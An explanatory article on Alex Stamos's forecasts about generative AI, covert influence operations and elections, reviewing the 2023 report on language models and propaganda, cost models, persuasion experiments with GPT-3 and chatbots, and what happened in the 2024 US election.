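# Alex Stamos on generative AI, disinformation and election integrity

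## Who is Alex Stamos, and what did the 2023 report on automated influence operations say?

Alex Stamos (born 1979) is an American computer security executive. He ran security at Facebook during the 2016 US presidential election, and in 2019 he founded the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO), a research group that studied the abuse of online services. In 2023 he told the US Senate that generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, lets one person do propaganda work that once took a team of 20 to 40. He drew on what he saw at Facebook and on research from his Stanford group, including a January 2023 report on language models, AI systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3 that produce text in response to text. Stamos did not write the report, but his argument follows it closely.

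### From Facebook to Stanford

Stamos came to Facebook from conventional computer security. He co-founded a consultancy, iSEC Partners, in 2004 and became chief security officer of Yahoo in 2014. He resigned a year later, when Yahoo's chief executive chose to obey a classified US government demand to scan customers' email, and took the same job at Facebook. In April 2017 Facebook published a white paper by Stamos and two co-authors on organised attempts to misuse the platform. People kept asking whether Russian operators had also bought advertising.

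In September 2017, Stamos (2017) disclosed on Facebook's own site that about 470 inauthentic accounts and Pages had spent about $100,000 on roughly 3,000 ads between June 2015 and May 2017. The accounts and Pages were linked to one another and probably run from Russia. PBS identified the group behind them as the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" whose staff post under false identities. The vast majority of the ads did not mention the election, voting or any candidate. They pushed divisive messages about race, immigration, gun rights and LGBT issues, from both ends of the political spectrum. Facebook also searched more broadly for ads with even a faint Russian connection, such as a buyer with a US internet address whose language setting was Russian, and found about $50,000 of possibly political spending on some 2,200 ads.

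These sums count only paid advertising. According to congressional testimony the following month, Russian content on Facebook may have reached about 126 million users, though that figure does not measure how many it influenced. Facebook shut the accounts down because they were fake, whether or not their posts were true. Stamos has since said that he deserves at least as much blame as any other Facebook executive for the company's failed response.

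He left in 2018 after disagreeing with other executives over how to deal with the Russian activity, and moved to Stanford. SIO opened the next year. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, a written statement for senators, Stamos (2023) said he aimed to combine academic research with practical work on hard technical and policy problems. SIO set up a partnership with the University of Washington that tracked false claims about voting in the 2020 and 2022 elections as they spread. Stamos stepped down in late 2023, months before Stanford cut the group back amid lawsuits and congressional investigations.

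The rest of his career has been commercial. In 2021 he started a consultancy with Chris Krebs, the former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency. The security firm SentinelOne bought it in late 2023 and made Stamos its chief trust officer. By 2025 he was chief security officer of Corridor, an AI security start-up, and in September 2026 he became chief information security officer of Cognition, which makes AI coding agents. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday’* that Stamos thinks attackers now run AI at almost no cost while defenders pay retail prices for the best models. He had made much the same point about propagandists three years earlier.

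### Houston, 2016, and the vocabulary

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions of a target audience. The definition applies regardless of who is behind the effort or whether the message is true. An operation can spread disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose, but it can also use a fake persona to share accurate news stories.

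Staff at the Internet Research Agency posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists, and sent direct messages to people in each group. In 2016 they used Facebook to organise both a protest outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston and a counter-protest against it. Most influence operations have no measurable effect, but this one clearly did, because neither crowd would have come without the agency.

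Each false identity in such an operation is called a persona. Investigators often catch personas through small slips, such as a misused idiom, a recurring grammatical error, or a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe. The other classic giveaway is copypasta, identical or near-identical text that many accounts post. Operators reuse text because writing fresh wording for hundreds of accounts takes a lot of labour, which a language model removes.

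An operation can also do damage without persuading anyone. If people suspect that anything online might be fake, they start to doubt reliable sources too, and politicians can exploit the doubt. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron wrote in 2019 of a "liar's dividend", the advantage a person gains when the existence of convincing fakes lets them dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Stamos raised the same danger with senators.

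### Who wrote the report

The report came out of a yearlong collaboration between SIO, OpenAI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. In October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, the partners brought together 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning for a two-day workshop. They circulated a white paper to the participants, then spent more months on research. They did not present the report as the participants' shared view.

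The report has six authors. Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein contributed for SIO, Girish Sastry and Matthew Gentzel for OpenAI, and Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova for CSET. Goldstein, the lead author, began the project as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford and finished it at CSET. The six share credit for the whole text. Stamos is not one of them, nor is he among the 23 workshop participants listed in the report. However, a footnote cites a 2019 *Washington Post* article that he wrote with DiResta and the political scientist Michael McFaul. The report cites it for the finding that 27% of African Americans in a 2005 study still believed a Soviet story from the 1980s that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory.

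In November 2023 Stamos cited the report to the Senate, as SIO research, to support the point that AI-written text "can be widely published with limited resources". Much of the rest of his statement also matches the report's analysis. Both describe lower costs, better writing in languages the propagandist does not speak well, interactive personas, and the loss of copypasta (repeated, copied text) as a clue. He described a separate experiment on AI-written propaganda as his own research with colleagues. He and Goldstein had published it with three others that April.

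### Actors, behaviour and content

Goldstein and colleagues sort their predictions with a scheme from the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates the actors who run an operation, the behaviour they use to spread its content, and the content itself. This is useful because one part can be genuine while another is not, as when real activists use fake automated accounts or fake accounts share real articles.

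The report predicted that more actors, and more kinds of actors, would run influence operations, because language models would make content cheaper to produce, just as social media had already made audiences cheaper to reach. It cites two trials. In October 2019, when Idaho asked the public about a change to its Medicaid health programme, a Harvard medical student submitted comments that GPT-2, a weaker predecessor of GPT-3, had written in the voice of ordinary citizens. Volunteers in a follow-up survey could not tell them from human comments. In 2022 a researcher took a freely downloadable model, trained it further on posts from the message board 4chan, and let it post there more than 30,000 times in three days. These trials are good evidence that one person with a free model could flood a forum, but not that anyone's opinion changed. It is also easy for a machine to pass as human on 4chan,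 where most people post anonymously.

The report also forecast a larger role for hired firms. Political actors already outsource influence operations to companies that otherwise look like ordinary marketing agencies. Because marketing agencies have many legitimate uses for a language model, an AI company that screens its customers will probably accept such a firm.

The 2023 report predicted that existing tactics would grow and new ones would appear. Operators who test a message on one platform before taking it to others could test far more messages. A website could show every reader a different article, written for that reader's age, location and politics, which would be more than any human staff could write. Chatbots could argue with targets one at a time. Some field evidence on volume came from researchers who sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, half written by GPT-3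 and half by students. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics and at indistinguishable rates on others. The report's cost argument rests on a short formula that compares the time a person needs to write a post with the time needed to check one.

On content, the report predicted that messages would become more credible and harder to discover. Greater credibility mainly helps propagandists who know little about their audience. The risk of discovery is clearest in the case of the Inside Syria Media Center, a Russian military intelligence front whose invented journalists placed articles in real publications. The deception failed when the personas began to plagiarise one another and an editor asked why. Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency later hired freelance writers, some of whom looked into their employer and exposed it. With a model that writes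 a new article in seconds, operators no longer need to plagiarise or hire writers.

The report has less direct evidence on short posts. It compares the most retweeted message from an Internet Research Agency campaign in Ghana with one that a language model wrote after seeing a few examples, and concludes that models could already match human work of this kind. The two messages do read alike, but a single pair can only illustrate that conclusion, not test it.

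The report therefore concluded with high confidence that language models would be useful to propagandists, though it was less clear how they would use them. *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, a summary by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues on SIO's website, adds that keeping the most advanced models private would not prevent such use, since operators would drift to open-source alternatives and states might pay for their own. These were still forecasts, and according to *Researchers*, CyberScoop's news story on the report's release, nobody had evidence at the time of a language model being used in a real influence campaign.

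### Four places to intervene

A propagandist who wants to use a language model needs four things: a model that can write realistic text, access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience that the output can influence. Goldstein and colleagues list possible countermeasures for each of these and assess whether a countermeasure is technically possible, whether the institutions concerned could and would carry it out, what harm it might do, and how much it would help. A countermeasure that does well on one of these criteria may do badly on another. For example, finding and deleting all AI-written text on the internet would solve the problem but is impossible, while warning people about such text is easy but would help much less.

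When building a model, developers could make it add a watermark to its output, a signal that identifies the output as AI-made. Researchers at Meta had done something similar with images. They made invisible changes to a model's training images and could then identify the model's output even when only 1% of those images had been changed. Text has far less room for a hidden pattern, especially in a single social media post, and if a pattern is obvious enough to detect, propagandists may be able to filter it out. Even if a watermark worked, they would switch to models without one unless every capable developer adopted it.

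AI companies have the most control at the model access stage, because they can restrict who uses their models and for what. But strict checks drive customers away, and they achieve little if people can use a competitor's model or a free one without them. This creates commercial pressure to loosen the checks. OpenAI, for example, once made applicants for GPT-3 describe their intended use, then moved to a faster and more automated sign-up.

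One proposal for distribution is a provenance standard, a technical format for recording where a piece of media came from and how it was changed. An industry coalition, C2PA, had drafted one that uses cryptographic signatures to attest to an item's date, author, device and edits. This approach suits photographs, but text is harder because the record is attached to a file and is lost when someone copies a paragraph. To track raw text around the web, engineers might have to change the basic protocol that delivers web pages. A record that names the author would also threaten people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

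The last stage, belief formation, concerns the audience, and the obvious measure is teaching media literacy. Some evidence suggests that this helps people tell real news from false. But existing courses on spotting fake accounts teach people to look for repetition and a lack of personal posts, which are faults a language model can avoid. The teaching can also backfire. In one line of experiments cited in the report, people who had learned about deepfakes became more likely to think that genuine videos were fake, an effect that would add to the liar's dividend.

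No measure on the list passed all four tests. The report concluded that only a combination of measures would make much difference, and that this would require AI companies, platforms and governments to cooperate in ways they were not. For example, a platform can see suspicious accounts, but only the AI company can check whether its model wrote their posts. Contact between governments and platforms carries the risk of jawboning, which is government pressure on platforms to remove or limit lawful speech. Stamos gave this risk much more weight in his Senate statement than the report had.

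### What the authors left out and left open

Goldstein and colleagues studied only text. They excluded synthetic media (images, audio or video made or altered by AI), including deepfakes, which imitate a real person or event. They chose text because researchers had studied it less, AI text seemed especially hard to recognise, and access to it was spreading fast. The report therefore doesn't cover fake recordings of candidates, which are a more familiar fear in elections. The authors called the work "inherently speculative", described its scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts, and did not endorse any countermeasure. They also acknowledged that several of them worked for AI developers, which may have influenced their view.

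The report names five main unknowns as of 2022. Events have dealt with them unevenly:

- When would easy text tools reach the public? This was settled before the report appeared: its table for 2022 lists no free online tool for producing state-of-the-art text at scale, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.
- What new abilities would ordinary research produce by accident? Much of this is settled, since general-purpose chatbots now hold long conversations and write long arguments, where the models of 2022 managed about 1,500 words at a time and little dialogue.
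- Would many actors invest heavily in language models? Companies did, and CyberScoop was already reporting a planned $10 billion from Microsoft for OpenAI in January 2023, but what governments have spent on models for propaganda is far harder to know.
- Would propagandists do better with specially built models than with general ones? This is half settled: a general model wrote persuasive propaganda in the experiment that Stamos co-authored, so a special one is not necessary, though it might still work better.
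- Would norms hold people back? Not reliably, to judge by the Republican primary of 2023, in which, as Stamos told senators, one of Donald Trump's rivals used AI to make fake images of him.

The report also raised a question that better tools could not answer, whether influence operations have effects in proportion to the attention they get. In the week it came out, researchers published a study of the Internet Research Agency's 2016 messages on Twitter and found no meaningful relationship between seeing them and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Goldstein told CyberScoop that it was critical to avoid "threat inflation", and that language models could be useful to propagandists even if not every operation that used them had a big effect.

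## Does generative AI make propaganda cheaper or more persuasive?

In April 2023, Stamos and his Stanford colleague Shelby Grossman held a webinar to preview their experiment on AI-written propaganda. Steven Rosenfeld, who covered it for Washington Monthly, quotes Stamos as saying that "the marginal cost has gone effectively to zero for content creation," meaning that once an operation is running, each additional item costs almost nothing to produce. That November, Stamos told senators that one person with free AI tools could replace a team of 20 to 40 in producing 100,000 pieces of English-language propaganda.

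He offered this comparison as a restatement of the experiment's conclusion that AI text could be as persuasive as real propaganda at lower cost. A later policy brief on the experiment from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, also refers to "significantly lower cost". But the experiment measured only persuasion, not working time or wages, and the Senate statement contains no calculation behind the figure of 20 to 40. The better evidence on cost is a formula in the January 2023 report and a fuller model that one of its authors built.

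### When AI text is cheaper

Goldstein and colleagues compare two ways of producing *n* usable posts. In the first, people write them. If a writer earns *w* an hour and writes *H* posts in that time, the campaign costs

*n* × *w*/*H*

In the second, a model writes drafts and a person decides which ones to post. If only a share *p* of the drafts is usable, the model has to write *n*/*p* of them. Each draft costs *c* in computing plus the reviewer's time, which is *w*/*R* if the reviewer gets through *R* drafts an hour. The campaign then costs

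(*n*/*p*) × (*c* + *w*/*R*)

For a model that anyone can download, or that serves many campaigns, *c* is little more than the price of electricity and drops out of the comparison. The wage and the number of posts cancel, and AI is cheaper whenever

*R*/*H* > 1/*p*

Using AI drafts saves time only if a person can find a usable one faster than they could write the post themselves. If 20% of drafts are usable, they must be able to review more than five in the time it takes to write one post. The authors thought this condition was easy to meet, and for short posts it is.

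The labour a model saves depends on how many of its drafts are usable and how quickly a person can review them. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign needs 100,000 posts. Writing them by hand at five an hour takes 20,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for 20 people. If 90% of a model's drafts are usable and a reviewer checks 100 an hour, the job takes about 1,111 hours, which one person could finish in under seven months. If only 20% are usable and the reviewer checks 50 an hour, it takes 10,000 hours, which is half the labour of writing by hand but about five years of work for one person.

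Stamos's claim therefore depends on much more than AI being cheaper. For one reviewer to match 20 writers, *p* × *R*/*H* has to reach 20. If writers produce five posts an hour and 90% of drafts are usable, the reviewer must clear 111 drafts an hour, or one every 32 seconds. Matching 40 writers would mean clearing one every 16 seconds. A person could review tweets at that pace but hardly articles, and Stamos did not say how long his "pieces" were. If the operator publishes drafts unread, the cost does fall to almost nothing, but the model's mistakes are published too.

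Micah Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) uses a similar formula in a fuller model. Musser took wages and quotas from job advertisements and press reports about the Internet Research Agency and an apparently related Russian outfit. The wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and the quotas from five to 25 posts an hour. Musser also assumed that reviewing a draft is two to ten times as fast as writing one, based on studies of programmers who use AI to complete their code. Because all these inputs are uncertain, the analysis runs 10,000 random combinations of them.

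A human-written post cost 44 cents on average. Having people review AI drafts became cheaper than having them write posts once about 25% of the drafts were usable (95% interval 12% to 51%). If 75% were usable, a campaign of ten million tweets would save about $3 million (interval $430,000 to $9.4 million), or roughly two-thirds of its content costs. Some campaigns are that large. According to data Twitter released, accounts linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted some 17 million tweets by the end of 2021.

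The remaining cost is about 14 cents a post, nearly all of it wages. "Effectively to zero" therefore fairly describes the machine's cost, but not the cost of a campaign in which people check the text. Musser also assumes that a reviewer is at most ten times as fast as a writer, so one reviewer could not replace 20 writers, the ratio Stamos gave senators. That limit may be too low, because programmers probably check code more carefully than a propagandist checks a tweet.

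Musser also asked whether AI companies could cancel the saving by detecting and banning propagandists. If a company caught about 4% of outputs and the propagandist had no other model to use, human writers would be cheaper again. But if a free model performs 90% as well, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million tweets. States also have little reason to train their own model. Training one for $4.6 million, roughly what GPT-3 cost to train, would pay off only beyond about 410 million posts.

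### GPT-3 against Russian and Iranian propaganda

Cheap text is of little use to a propagandist if it persuades fewer people. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which Stamos co-wrote, compared GPT-3's writing with real propaganda. The researchers took six short articles that journalists or other researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Russia or Iran. One claimed that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three versions per topic, and the researchers discarded drafts only for being too long or too short.

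In December 2021, the researchers surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each respondent rated the main claims on four topics without reading anything about them, then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated the main claims on those. The table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

| What respondents had read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
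| GPT-3, all versions | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, minus versions that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts | 46.4% |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts, best version per topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3 on its own came within four points of the originals. Two tests added a little human help. In one, a person read all 18 GPT-3 articles and removed the two that did not make the intended claim. In the other, the researchers cleaned up the English in the examples and stated the main point plainly. After either step, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Keeping 16 of the 18 articles also gives a rough value of 89% for *p* in the cost formula, and Musser cites the result for that purpose.

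The 52.7% is weaker evidence than the rest because it uses only the version for each topic that scored highest with respondents. The highest of three scores partly reflects luck, and the originals had no such advantage because there was only one of each. A real propagandist would have to guess the winner in advance or pay to test the drafts first. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could roughly match this propaganda, but not that it could beat it.

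All six figures also come from an artificial situation. Respondents were given the article to read, whereas most people online would scroll past it. They answered right after reading, so the experiment cannot show whether their agreement lasted a week. Several of the claims were obscure enough that many people probably had no existing opinion about them. The original articles were also a weak standard for comparison, since only 38.7% of respondents found them trustworthy.

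The paper argues that its results may instead be a lower bound on what language models can do compared with human propagandists, because newer models write better and a campaign could show each person many articles rather than the single one used in the experiment. The argument about newer models is stronger now that GPT-3, the model tested, is many generations old. The experiment did not test the effect of repeated exposure.

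### A Russian-linked site that switched to AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studies a real operation that adopted AI while it was running. DC Weekly posed as an American news site and belonged to a Russian operation that the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. Until September 2023, it mostly copied articles from The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and the Russian state outlet RT, and inserted its own name. On 20 September it began to use GPT-3 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators left traces of the model in the published articles. One article from the first day carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it, and others included the model's notes about the slant it had applied, such as a cynical tone towards NATO.

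The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. Its subjects also shifted towards guns, crime and international news. A measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measure averages how many topics each article mixes, so it is only an indirect guide to the range of the whole site. To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. The older articles persuaded slightly more people, but the difference was not significant, and respondents found the site equally credible in both periods.

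This fits Stamos's forecast of higher volume without a loss of quality, but it is a poor test of his claim about cost. The researchers do not know what the operation spent and cannot rule out that other things changed in the same weeks. More importantly, the AI replaced copying and pasting, which was already almost free, rather than writers. The operators gained text that a web search could not match to its source, and they could give mainstream stories the slant they wanted.

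The stray notes suggest that hardly anyone read the drafts before they were posted. In terms of the cost formula, the operators also saved the reviewer's wage, but the notes left in the posts revealed how they worked.

### Chatbots and fake personas

Stamos also warned senators about "automated, interactive fake personas", which would converse with people, whereas older bots only posted messages. Since 2025, researchers have measured how such conversations affect political opinions.

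*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model in one test and 52% more in another. The GPT-3 experiment left open whether the effects last. This study found that they partly do for chatbots, with between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remaining a month later.

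Giving the model personal information about the participant increased persuasion by less than half a percentage point on average. This counts against a common fear, which Stamos shared when he told senators that AI would allow "more refined targeting". Telling the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence worked much better, raising the average shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because explicitly telling a model to use made-up information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

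The study also supports Stamos's view of who could do this. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose among replies from a small, free model that can run on a laptop. The small model then persuaded people about as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes another experiment, published in *Nature* in December 2025, in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the result may not carry over to a real campaign.

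*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare, but the AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching, which included practice against the AI, narrowed the gap without closing it. The AI normally answered almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The gap between the AI and the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and length.

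The slowed-down AI is the closer model for the covert operations in Stamos's forecast, because a fake persona has to pass for a person, and an account that replies with 300 words in under a second gives itself away. The slowed-down AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared human expert. But such an expert cost the researchers £30 an hour plus bonuses and can hold only one conversation at a time, while software can hold thousands. For covert personas, then, AI's advantage is mostly that it makes skilled labour cheap, which was Stamos's starting point.

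In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In two studies, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, which makes it risky to infer behaviour from surveys of agreement such as the GPT-3 experiment. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An operation like the one that brought two opposing crowds to a Houston street in 2016 needs such people.

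*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief warnings cut a chatbot's persuasive effect by about 46%. But people who think they are chatting with a fellow citizen have no reason to apply a warning about chatbots.

### Cheap content and scarce attention

Some AI researchers think the threat is overhyped because propaganda was cheap long before language models. Musser replies in CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, a summary for policymakers, that a well-run team would almost certainly save money on content. But Musser's figures partly support the sceptics. At 44 cents a post, ten million human-written tweets cost $4.4 million. Saving $3 million of that would matter to a private firm selling influence campaigns, but the full price would not have deterred a government. Musser adds that maintaining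 a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing its content, because platforms keep finding and removing the accounts. AI text does not directly reduce that expense.

Readers are even harder to find. The participants in the chatbot experiments had signed up for a survey, and most were paid to take part. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues write that people may not choose to sit through long political arguments with a machine, which they call a "critical bottleneck". The petition study similarly suggests that getting people to engage at all may matter more than the chatbot's technique.

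Stamos's claim was about the cost of creating content, so none of this strictly contradicts it. The disagreement is over what follows from it. In his Senate statement Stamos treats distribution as a problem that social media had already solved, by "making it possible for just about anyone to spread anything". If so, writing was the last obstacle for propagandists, and AI removes it. Sceptics answer that few of the people who post get noticed, and that producing more text does not increase the attention available. The evidence so far favours the sceptics. The experiments show large effects on people who are already reading or chatting, but none shows that AI makes it easier to get people to start.

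One reply on Stamos's side comes from the paper on the GPT-3 experiment, in which Goldstein and colleagues suggest that propagandists could put the money they save on writing into fake accounts and convincing websites. They conclude that detecting this infrastructure will become more important. Such detection works whether a human or a machine wrote the text.

DC Weekly offers evidence for both sides. The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look real. Its successes were invented stories, most of them about Ukrainian corruption. One of these, that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, spread because tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. But losing the site did not set its operators back much. Within months of the exposure, several new sites built the same way were posing as news outlets from other American cities.

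## What did Stamos expect AI to do to elections, and what happened?

Stamos made his main forecasts about AI and elections in 2023. That November, he told the Senate that the risks "should not be overblown" and should not become a reason to restrict fundamental AI research. He also said the threat was no longer hypothetical, because people were already using AI to deceive voters. Much of what he said about who would use AI proved correct in the 2024 elections, but there is no good evidence that AI changed a result.

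### Five forecasts

The forecasts come from the April 2023 webinar, the Senate statement of 8 November, and a podcast interview a week later, TWiT's *This Week in Google 742, Transcript* (2023). Events can test five of them:

- AI content would inundate the 2024 elections. This is Washington Monthly's paraphrase of the webinar, so Stamos's own wording may have been milder.
- US campaigns, which used to test a handful of ads on a chosen audience, could generate 1,000 and try them on 20 or even 100 segments of the electorate. He described this as something AI made possible and set no date for it.
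- China and Iran "will surely utilize generative AI", as well as Russia, and foreign propaganda would target both parties.
- People would enter a "nihilistic age where nobody believes anything", in which anyone could deny real events.
- Fakes would matter more in congressional and local races than in the presidential one.

On the podcast, Stamos said he had long thought the fear of a presidential deepfake "overblown", because experts and journalists would examine it at once and the candidate would refute it. He thought it highly unlikely that such material would change what people thought of Trump or Biden. But a House race may be decided by 1,000 or 2,000 votes out of a couple of hundred thousand. Local news has shrunk, so the people who could refute a fake might never see it.

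When the host asked what worried him most about the coming election, Stamos named the platforms before AI. Meta had decided to accept ads claiming that the 2020 election was stolen, and Twitter had got rid of the teams that enforced its rules. He also told both audiences that the worst current abuse of AI imagery targeted individuals, above all through fake nudes of people who were not famous.

The election cases he cited to the Senate were all recent. In June 2023 Ron DeSantis's campaign for the Republican nomination published what appeared to be AI-generated pictures of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whom many Republicans blamed for pandemic restrictions. In Slovakia, a fake recording of an opposition leader discussing how to rig the vote spread days before the September election. In October a fake clip portrayed Keir Starmer, then leader of Britain's opposition,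 swearing at his staff.

These cases show that AI fakes were already being used in politics, but they do little to support his argument about small races because their targets were all nationally known. The Slovak case comes closest, because the recording appeared during a legally required pause in campaigning, which made it harder to rebut. The politician's party lost and some commentators blamed the fake, but the loss could easily have had other causes.

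### What he said during the 2024 campaign

Stamos commented on the campaign mainly on *Moderated Content*, a podcast with the Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek. Early in 2024 they discussed robocalls that imitated Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, and sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift. Douek asked in the show notes whether "the deepfake apocalypse" had finally arrived. Both incidents fitted what Stamos had said in November. The fake Biden calls drew immediate national attention, and in the other case strangers had used software to make nude images of a woman.

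That spring OpenAI published its first report on covert influence operations that used its models. The notes for the episode about the report describe existing campaigns with limited reach. They compare this with research from SIO, which had found AI images spreading widely on Facebook as spam. The notes do not include Stamos's opinion of OpenAI's findings.

Stamos said much more about Iran's hack of the Trump campaign. In Stanford Law School's *News Update 8/13*, a transcript from August 2024, he says hackers probably linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard had broken into the Gmail account of at least one Trump adviser and the Microsoft accounts of several campaign officials. They used spear-phishing, which means sending messages written to trick a particular person into giving up access. He did not consider this sophisticated. Someone calling himself Robert then sent internal documents from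 an AOL account to at least three news outlets. Stamos thought Robert was quite possibly an Iranian persona, though investigators had not yet said so.

The outlets did not publish the documents, whereas in 2016 Politico ran a live blog on the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. Stamos called that theft and leak "by far the more influential component" of Russia's 2016 effort, compared with the trolling that made the Internet Research Agency famous. He had expected other countries to copy it, as they had copied earlier cyberattacks. His account does not involve AI. He and Krebs discussed the hack again a week later on Risky Business' *Wide World of Cyber* (2024).

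TWiT (2024) recorded him again on 27 October, nine days before the vote. TWiT's *Foreign Interference in 2024 Election Reaches New Heights, Security Experts Warn*, a summary of the episode that AI wrote and a person edited, quotes Stamos as saying that he saw more foreign interference than in any earlier American election. According to the summary, Russia now had a specific aim, to shift American opinion on the war in Ukraine, and had paid American influencers to help. Stamos suspected that prosecutors had caught only a fraction of such schemes. He said China was focusing on congressional races and Iran on Trump's campaign.

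Stamos accepted that an effect on the election result would be hard to prove, but he took the number of Republicans who believed Vladimir Putin over US intelligence agencies as a sign that the foreign operations were working. That is weak evidence, since American politicians and broadcasters were also attacking those agencies, openly and to far larger audiences. His alarm about foreign interference had grown since 2023, but the methods he emphasized were hacking, leaking and paying influencers, none of which needs generative AI.

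Since the vote he has moved further into commercial security. His 2026 remarks to Constantin about cheap AI concerned attacks on software, not elections.

### Who used AI in 2024, and how much

Stamos was right about the countries. OpenAI's report covered five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that it had disrupted in three months. According to Quartz, the operators used OpenAI's models to write comments and long articles in several languages, do research and debug simple code. LAist's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China* adds that they invented names and biographies for fake accounts and made it look as though people were responding to their posts. The operators produced more and made fewer mistakes, but OpenAI found no meaningful increase in their audience as a result.

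A later OpenAI report dealt directly with the US election. BABL AI's *OpenAI Report Warns of Growing Use of AI in Influence* describes an Iranian operation, STORM-2035, that used AI models to write political posts in English and Spanish for X and Instagram. Some posts addressed Latino and Venezuelan communities. Stamos expected AI to make it easier for foreigners to write for such groups in their own language.

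His claim about both parties is harder to settle. He had good grounds for it: a 2022 study by his Stanford team found that Iranian and Chinese networks mostly attacked Republicans. One Chinese network posed as a grassroots group of Floridians opposed to Senator Marco Rubio. In 2024 he heard that Iran's hackers had targeted both presidential campaigns but succeeded only against Trump's. But hackers collect whatever they can from friends and enemies, so their targets do not show which side the AI-written propaganda favoured.

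OpenAI can see only its own users, so its count of five is a minimum. The operations it catches may be clumsier than those it misses, and it has a commercial interest in finding that its product did little harm. Stamos had said on the podcast that anyone making deepfakes to affect an election would be extremely unlikely to use official tools from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. He expected them to use modified open models instead. State-linked operators evidently did use ChatGPT for ordinary text, but operators who used only open models would not appear in OpenAI's count.

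The same problem affects the forecast of a flood of AI content. Shelby Grossman, who presented the webinar with Stamos, said there was no good way to detect AI text from a sophisticated operator, so nobody can say what share of political posts in 2024 were written by AI. AI images were easier to spot, and the SIO research suggests that Facebook did get a flood of them, posted by people who wanted clicks. The images were surreal or sentimental, and the best known showed a Jesus made of shrimp.

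### A thousand ads

The parts of the advertising system Stamos described already existed at the time. The Democratic National Committee was using AI to write and test fundraising emails, and in April 2023 the Republican National Committee released an attack ad with a caption saying that AI had made all its images. Neither effort came near the scale Stamos described, 1,000 ads on 100 segments.

Suppose that 1% of viewers click on a typical ad, and a campaign wants to recognise one that gets 1.2%. A common rule of thumb for the number of people who must see each ad is

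16 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the usual click rate and *d* is the difference the campaign hopes to detect. Here that comes to about 40,000 people. Testing 1,000 ads on 100 segments means 100,000 combinations and so about four billion views, or 15 for every adult in the United States. At an assumed price of $10 per thousand views, the test would cost $40 million.

A platform's software can sharply reduce the cost of testing by dropping weak ads early, and a campaign would want to show people ads anyway. But although AI removes the cost of making the ads, the campaign must still pay to show them to voters. A presidential campaign could afford this testing but a House candidate could not, even though Stamos thought targeted ads might have the most effect in small races. The benefit may also be modest, since personal information added little to persuasion in the 2025 chatbot study by Hackenburg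 and colleagues.

### Denying real events

Stamos said the liar's dividend works in two ways. Someone with a stake in the matter calls genuine evidence fake, or people privately dismiss whatever conflicts with their beliefs. In November 2023 he said he was seeing this all the time in the war between Israel and Hamas.

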